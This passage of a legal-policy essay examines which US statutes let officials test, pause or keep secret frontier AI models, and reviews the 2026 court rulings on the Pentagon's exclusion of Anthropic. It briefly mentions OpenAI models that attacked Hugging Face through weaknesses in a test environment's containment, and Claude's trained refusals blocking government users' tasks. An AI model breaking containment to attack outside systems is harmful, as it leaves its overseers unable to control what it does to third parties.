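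Sharma doubts that a true ban on downloads would be lawful, and notes that every restriction Congress has enacted works through government purchasing. For example, the defence bill passed in December 2025 gave the Pentagon 30 days to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems. These rules are legally secure because the government is choosing its own suppliers. They protect government data but don't address private misuse. MacCarthy (2026), in *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, prefers mandatory safety testing for models from any country. Such a rule would avoid IEEPA's limits, but it would need a new statute and would still have to bind someone in the United States, probably whoever hosts the model.

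### Patents and foreign investors

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government impose secrecy on a purely American inventor. When someone applies for a patent, defence agencies can examine the application. If they conclude that disclosure would harm national security, the patent office orders the inventor to keep the invention secret and withholds the patent. The order lasts up to a year and can be renewed. An inventor who wilfully breaks it faces up to two years in prison, and the government may owe the inventor compensation for the order. In recent years more than 5,000 orders have been in force at a time. George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, received one in 1978 for an encryption device. The government withdrew the order within months, after protests.

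The Invention Secrecy Act could keep a patent application from revealing a dangerous technique, but it cannot require testing or stop anyone from running a model. An AI developer can also avoid the Act by not applying for a patent, since it can keep a training method as a trade secret and needs no patent to publish weights.

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies led by the Treasury, reviews deals that could give a foreign person control of an American business. Its powers come from another part of the DPA, one that does not expire. CFIUS also reviews smaller foreign stakes that bring a board seat or access to sensitive information at certain companies, such as those with critical technologies or large amounts of personal data.

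The committee can demand information and attach conditions to a deal, such as keeping the investor away from model weights. The president can block the deal or order the investor to sell. Courts cannot review the president's findings, but in *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014) the appeals court in Washington, DC, held that a Chinese-owned company forced to sell its wind farms should have been shown the unclassified evidence and given a chance to respond.

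CFIUS assesses the danger posed by a foreign owner, not by the model itself. A Saudi or Chinese investor could give the committee leverage over a developer's security, but the committee would lose that leverage once the investor withdrew. The November rescission of the export-control entry for model weights may also have narrowed the committee's reach, because "critical technologies" are mostly items on control lists. A chatbot company with data on millions of users might still come under the personal-data rules.

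### Information that is secret from its creation

The ordinary classification system covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls, so officials cannot use it to classify a private laboratory's own research. The Atomic Energy Act can restrict private research. Under the Act, information about the design of nuclear weapons, the production of nuclear material and the use of that material to produce energy is "Restricted Data" unless the government declassifies it. Lawyers call this information "born secret" because the restriction applies from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person has never seen a government document. The attorney general can ask a court to stop a disclosure, and anyone who discloses Restricted Data with reason to believe it will injure the United States can go to prison.

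A language model might produce Restricted Data by combining public physics papers. The government could then ask a court under the Act to stop the developer from distributing those answers. It is less clear whether the weights themselves would be Restricted Data, since they contain no design that anyone could read. The Act does not require developers to test their models for this ability, and a private company would struggle to do so alone, because its staff may not know which answers are right. In 2025 Anthropic announced that it had worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration on a classifier to detect dangerous nuclear questions, but this work was voluntary.

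Only one case has tested the Act against the press. In 1979 Howard Morland, a freelance journalist, wrote an article for *The Progressive*, a Wisconsin magazine, explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. He had no access to classified documents and relied on published sources, interviews and visits to weapons plants. The magazine sent the draft to the Department of Energy to check its accuracy. The department said it contained Restricted Data, and the government sued to stop publication.

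On 26 March Judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction. He accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide but thought it could help a medium-sized country build a hydrogen bomb sooner. He reasoned that wrongly refusing the injunction could lead to nuclear war, while wrongly granting it would delay one article. He distinguished the Pentagon Papers case because those documents were historical and no statute had authorised an injunction against publishing them, whereas the Atomic Energy Act expressly provided for this one.

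The magazine appealed, but the appeals court never ruled. Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who studied nuclear weapons as a hobby, wrote a letter containing much of the same information, which a newspaper in Madison printed on 16 September. The government dropped the case the next day, and *The Progressive* published Morland's article in its November issue.

*United States v. Progressive* is a trial judge's provisional ruling, which no other court has to follow. It can still support an argument that a short injunction is lawful when a specific statute authorises it and the information could help someone build a weapon of mass destruction. The government would find it much harder to use the ruling against a model that is good at hacking, because Congress has passed no similar statute on cyberattacks.

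Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, consider the Atomic Energy Act a reasonable precedent for classifying sensitive AI research. They accept that Congress would have to pass a new law and the government would have to convince a court of a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. They also describe a case where secrecy may have worked. In 1940, physicists outside Germany held back a paper showing that graphite would be excellent for slowing neutrons in a reactor. German scientists measured graphite's properties wrongly and turned to heavy water, but never obtained enough of it.

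Secrecy helped in 1940 because few people could do the experiment and the Germans got it wrong. By 1979 a hobbyist could work out most of what the government was trying to hide. AI looks more like the 1979 case, because open models are only months behind the best closed ones in cyber capability. A secrecy law might delay the spread of an unusual training method, but it would do little about a capability that several laboratories were about to reach anyway.

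### Which powers apply to the four cases?

| Power | Does it need a foreign link? | Test | Report | Pause | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPA Title I | No | Indirectly, by ordering access | No | Only by diverting scarce resources | No |
| DPA section 705 | No | Doubtful | Yes | No | No |
| IEEPA sanctions | Yes, a foreign threat and a foreign interest in property | No | On foreign-linked dealings | Of foreign-linked dealings | No |
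| Executive Order 13873 | Yes, technology from a foreign adversary | As a condition of approval | Yes | Can ban use, unless the Berman Amendment applies | No |
| Invention Secrecy Act | No, but needs a patent application | No | No | No | Yes |
| CFIUS | Yes, a foreign investor | As a condition of the deal | Yes | Of the deal | Can keep information from the investor |
| Atomic Energy Act | No | No | No | Of disclosures of nuclear data | Yes |

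For an American developer's hosted model, the president could use section 705 to demand test results before launch and Title I to try to get early access for government testers. Even if the results were alarming, none of these statutes would clearly let the president hold the model back from Americans. The president could use IEEPA to cut off foreign users but, as the Harvard Law Review observes, the Treasury has no direct equivalent of the letter that BIS sent to Anthropic.

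Section 705 could require a developer planning to publish weights to disclose its release date, which would give BIS the warning it needs to act before the upload. The secrecy statutes would stop publication only if the weights revealed nuclear data or an invention in a patent application. IEEPA is weakest here because publishing a file worldwide closely resembles exporting information.

Section 705 is the strongest of these powers over a model that only its developer uses, and it applies even if the developer has no foreign staff, customers or investors. Reports like those Biden's order required would have informed the government of the capabilities of the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face. They probably would not have revealed the weaknesses in the test environment unless Commerce had asked about containment. Even then, Commerce could not have ordered OpenAI to postpone the test.

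The foreign link is easy to prove for a foreign open-weight model, so the legal dispute would instead be about the Berman Amendment. Sanctions and Executive Order 13873 would bind American hosts and businesses, and section 705 could require those hosts to report how much computing their customers use to run the model. In theory, a ban on use would also cover someone running the same weights on a private server, but officials would seldom find out.

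## How do courts limit national-security pressure on AI developers?

National-security statutes rarely let officials hold back a model outright, but officials can pressure its developer by ending purchases of its products, labeling it a security threat or making requests that are risky to refuse. In 2026, two federal courts ruled on the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic and reached different conclusions within a month.

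### The San Francisco ruling

The Pentagon had given Anthropic until 27 February to drop its limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. That afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic did not help during a six-month phase-out. Just over an hour later, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he was having Anthropic designated a supply-chain risk, and that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Just Security pointed out that this ban went far beyond his legal authority. 10 U.S.C. 3252 lets the secretary bypass normal contracting rules to keep a risky supplier out of sensitive military systems, but it does not let him stop a contractor from using Anthropic's Claude for unrelated work such as payroll.

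On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. Lin rejected the government's argument that a contract negotiation involves no speech, because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued in public about how far governments should use AI for surveillance and war.

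Lin had unusually direct evidence of motive. The designation relied on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who was negotiating the contract. Michael wrote that Anthropic's risk level had increased partly because it was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner" in the press. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, which treated Anthropic as a suspected saboteur, Michael emailed the company that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

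The government could still have won this claim by proving that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused quietly. Lin found that it had not proved this. Anthropic's limits had applied for two years, during which the Pentagon gave the company a top-secret clearance. Nobody recorded a supply-chain concern until the dispute became public.

Lin also found that the government had denied Anthropic due process. It had damaged the company's reputation and taken away its right to compete for federal contracts, so it should have shown Anthropic the accusations first and let it respond, unless there was an emergency. An early response would have been useful because Anthropic had an answer to the main concern in the memo, that it could switch Claude off or alter it during a military operation. Anthropic showed that it has no access to models running on military systems, and the government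 eventually dropped the point.

Finally, Lin held that the designation violated section 3252. The statute covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. She read this to mean covert acts, such as planting malicious code, not a supplier's open refusal of a contract term. Hegseth had also skipped required steps, because he never explained why milder measures would not work and the risk assessment came from Michael instead of the under secretary for intelligence. The government conceded that no statute supported the ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic.

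### The D.C. Circuit ruling

Hegseth had also excluded Anthropic under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (41 U.S.C. 4713). Companies can challenge these exclusions only in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, so Anthropic had to file a second case there. In April the court refused to suspend the exclusion during the lawsuit. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against the danger of judges managing how the military obtains AI in wartime, as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

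On 25 September a D.C. Circuit panel upheld the exclusion by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas's majority opinion applies a broader definition of risk. Under the 2018 Act, the threat can come from "any person" who may sabotage a product, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" or "otherwise manipulate" it to disrupt its use. Katsas noted that Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks, and that these restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. A recent dispute over an overseas operation had also left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform when needed.

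The majority rejected the First Amendment claim because it found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting AI regulation. Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) had raised a similar question in March, comparing Anthropic to a company that sells the National Park Service humane traps for wolves. If the service wanted to kill the wolves and the company's terms forbade it, the service could buy other traps, but it would not need to declare the company a danger to the country.

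The due-process claim also failed, because the Pentagon had notified Anthropic promptly and then let it contest the exclusion. The Act normally requires notice before an exclusion but allows later notice when an urgent security interest requires immediate action.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She had said at the May hearing that she saw no evidence of maliciousness, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Her colleagues were more worried about the technology. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box" and that Katsas thought the model might not work as the government wanted.

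That worry applies to every frontier model, because all the leading developers train their models to refuse some requests and none can fully predict what a model will do. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), published by CCIA, a trade association that supported Anthropic in the case, argues that the ruling widens the meaning of "supply chain risk" and leaves contractors uncertain. The criticism is fair because a developer's own safety restrictions can now count as evidence against it. Developers that accept the Pentagon's terms face less risk, since the majority also relied on Anthropic's refusal to accept them.

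Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the panel for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's words suggest it had other threats in mind. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case because the circuit has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending in November.

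### How can both rulings stand?

| | District court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
| Who can pose the risk | An adversary | Any person |
| Actions under review | Trump's order, Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings, and the section 3252 designation | The section 4713 exclusion |
| Main reason for those actions | Anthropic's public criticism | Its refusal of a contract term |
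| Due process | Anthropic should have had notice first | Prompt notice and a later chance to respond were enough |

The two courts reviewed different actions under different statutes, and neither has to follow the other. Their rulings are compatible in practice. The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its information systems and out of contractors' work on them, but it cannot stop those contractors from using Claude for unrelated business. Civilian agencies cannot cut Anthropic off merely to carry out Trump's order.

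The findings about motive are harder to reconcile, because Michael's memo was central to both cases. Lin's explanation is convincing for Trump's order and the ban on contractors, which went far beyond what the military needed to protect its systems. The D.C. Circuit's explanation is more plausible for the exclusion, since a buyer has an ordinary reason to avoid a supplier that rejects its terms. But the Pentagon could have acted on that reason by ending its contracts, without invoking a security statute.

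The government had already appealed a preliminary order Lin issued in March, and both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. If the Ninth Circuit accepts Lin's view of the motive, the Supreme Court may have to settle the matter.

### Voluntary review under Executive Order 14409

While Anthropic's lawsuits continued, the administration also set up a review system for other developers. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before their release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, so in theory a developer that refuses to participate can still release its model.

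In practice, refusing a government request could be risky, since Commerce has shown it can take a model offline with an export order. OpenAI agreed when the administration asked it to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners. The Information reported in early November that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework. Developers therefore cannot look up what test result would lead officials to ask for a delay.

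Early access would still be valuable for safety. Thirty days would let American testers give officials results like the UK AI Security Institute's on GPT-6.2 Astra before a model's release instead of after it.

### When does a request become coercion?

In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court held that an officially voluntary system was an unconstitutional prior restraint. A Rhode Island commission had sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unsuitable for young people, thanked them in advance for their cooperation and reminded them that it could recommend prosecutions. Police officers then visited the distributors to ask what they had done in response. One distributor stopped selling the listed books, although the commission had no power to ban anything. The Court reasoned that people do not lightly ignore "thinly veiled threats" of prosecution.

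The Court applied the same principle in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo, New York's insurance regulator, had allegedly told the insurance market Lloyd's that she would overlook some of its violations if it stopped insuring gun groups such as the National Rifle Association. The justices unanimously let the NRA's claim proceed. Officials may criticise a group and try to persuade others to avoid it, but they may not use threats to suppress its speech. Four questions help courts tell the difference:

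- What words and tone did the official use?
- Did the official have power over the recipient?
- Did the recipient understand the words as a threat?
- Did the official mention consequences for refusing?

Trump's February post would be easy to classify as a threat, but the GPT-5.6 request is less clear. Officials had power over OpenAI, as Commerce had shown with Anthropic, the company's main rival. But the public does not know exactly what officials told OpenAI, and the company may also have had its own reasons to agree, such as avoiding an embarrassing accident. If an official mentioned an export letter, the request was probably coercive. If officials only described a worrying test result and asked for two more weeks, a court would probably call it persuasion, even though OpenAI knew what had happened to Anthropic.

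These cases protect only speech. If releasing a model is not speech, a developer that officials pressured into delaying a release would instead have to argue that the officials had no legal power to carry out their threat. A developer's public statements are protected either way. Lin cited *Vullo* when she rejected the government's claim that its dispute with Anthropic was purely commercial.

### Who would sue?

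The developer is the obvious plaintiff but may be unwilling to sue, because it will need the government's goodwill for its next model. Anthropic sued the Pentagon but negotiated with Commerce over the June order. The Pentagon's measures had no end date, and Anthropic estimated they could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue. Commerce, by contrast, let both models return within three weeks.

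In *Bantam Books*, publishers sued after their distributor gave in to government pressure and stopped selling their books. In *Vullo*, the NRA sued after Lloyd's gave in and agreed to stop insuring it. An AI developer, by contrast, usually both makes the model and receives the government's request, so if it complies, there is no separate company to object. If officials pressed Hugging Face to delete another company's model weights, that company could object.

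Customers could claim a right to receive a model's answers, but *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) makes such claims difficult. Two states and several social media users sued over federal officials' efforts to have platforms remove posts, including posts about Covid-19. The Supreme Court held that the plaintiffs lacked standing, partly because the platforms might have removed the posts under their own policies. A business shut out of GPT-5.6 could more easily show that the government was responsible, because OpenAI acted at the government's request. But the restriction was temporary, and the business might regain access before a judge could rule, as Legion LegalTech did.

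Even a plaintiff with a good claim may recover nothing. In 2025 an appeals court held that Vullo was immune from damages, because earlier cases had not clearly established that her alleged conduct was unlawful.

### Can officials stretch an old statute?

If a developer refused a request, officials would need legal authority to compel it. In 1952 President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled against him because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him that power. Congress had considered granting it five years earlier and decided against it. Justice Robert Jackson wrote in a separate opinion, which later courts have often followed, that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised an action and smallest when Congress has opposed it. When Congress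 has been silent, the president acts in a "zone of twilight" between the two.

An order to withhold a model from Americans would probably fall in that zone if it relied on no statute. The president would have a weak case, because Truman also argued that the country's defence required him to act, and lost.

Anthropic made a *Youngstown* argument against Trump's order to federal agencies, and Lin rejected it. She found that the company had mentioned a few contracting statutes only in passing and had not shown that the president clearly exceeded his constitutional powers. A president has much more control over what agencies buy than over what private companies sell, so a developer would have a stronger argument if the president told it not to release a model.

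Officials are more likely to rely on a broad reading of a statute. Judges often had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute until *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), when the Supreme Court told them to decide for themselves what a statute means. The ruling seems to help a developer that disputes Commerce's view that answering a prompt is an export.

But *Loper Bright* is based on the Administrative Procedure Act, which mostly does not apply to BIS, so a developer suing the bureau would still have to meet the demanding *Changji Esquel* test. *Loper Bright* would help more in a criminal case, where the judge would have to interpret the export rules independently, but few executives would risk prison to get that ruling.

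Another argument rests on the major questions doctrine, under which the Supreme Court expects clear authorisation from Congress when an agency claims a power of vast economic and political significance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court used the doctrine to stop the Environmental Protection Agency from pushing power companies away from coal under an old provision of the Clean Air Act. A general power to decide which AI models Americans may use would probably be significant enough for the doctrine to apply.

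It is uncertain how far the major questions doctrine applies to national security. In February 2026, the Court held by six votes to three in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that IEEPA, which lets presidents "regulate" imports in an emergency, did not authorise the tariffs Trump had imposed under it. Chief Justice John Roberts stressed that taxation belongs to Congress and that no president had used IEEPA this way in its roughly 50 years. But only two other justices joined the part of his opinion that relied on the doctrine. The other three in the majority thought that ordinary statutory interpretation was enough, and Justice Brett Kavanaugh argued in dissent that the doctrine should not apply to foreign affairs.

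The ruling does not affect powers that IEEPA clearly grants, such as blocking dealings with a foreign company, so it would do little to help Moonshot against sanctions. It would help a developer more if the government used a statute in an unprecedented way. Before June, Commerce had never treated the use of a hosted model as an export that needed a licence, and a developer could compare that history to the history Roberts relied on.

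### How much discretion should officials have?

Judges defer to the executive more readily on predictions about security than on the meaning of a statute. The D.C. Circuit majority accepted the Pentagon's judgment that Claude might fail when the military needed it. Judge Lin also recognised that she owed the government deference, but she found no specific reason to think Anthropic would sabotage its own model.

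The D.C. Circuit does not always side with the Pentagon. In August it held that the Pentagon should have heard from Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors, before labelling it a Chinese military company. But the court left the label in place while the Pentagon reconsidered.

It is reasonable to give officials some discretion, because they may have to act within hours, on intelligence they cannot publish, against a capability that no statute mentions. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, also argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when a supplier of essential AI reserves control over lawful uses. That uncertainty is a good reason to choose another supplier, which Lin left the Pentagon free to do, but it does not justify forbidding a shipbuilder to use Claude in its civilian work.

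A need for speed or secrecy does not explain the government's treatment of Anthropic. Hegseth let the military keep using Claude for up to six months, which suggests he did not think the danger was urgent. The government also filed its entire record in the California case on the public docket. In cases that do involve secrets, judges can read classified evidence in private. A brief pause with quick court review, as in *Freedman*, would give officials most of the speed they need with much less room for abuse.

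Without published standards, it is hard to tell whether officials are favouring one company. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the government's break with Anthropic. In a leaked memo that Lin's ruling describes, Amodei told his staff that Anthropic was out of favour partly because it had not supported Trump. This does not prove favouritism, since OpenAI may have accepted terms that Anthropic refused. But because the review framework is also unpublished, outsiders cannot check whether two equally capable models receive the same treatment.

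The greater harm to AI safety may be that developers say less about their models' risks. Amodei had told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet operate autonomous weapons reliably, which a buyer needs to know. Michael then cited Amodei's public statements in a memo as evidence that the company was untrustworthy. In a brief to Lin's court, 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the government's actions would chill professional debate about AI's risks.

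Disclosure laws such as SB 53 depend on developers assessing their models candidly. A developer that expects officials to use a frank assessment against it has a reason to test less or write less down. The framework could reduce this problem by including a promise that officials will not punish a developer merely for reporting a danger, but an unpublished promise would reassure few developers.
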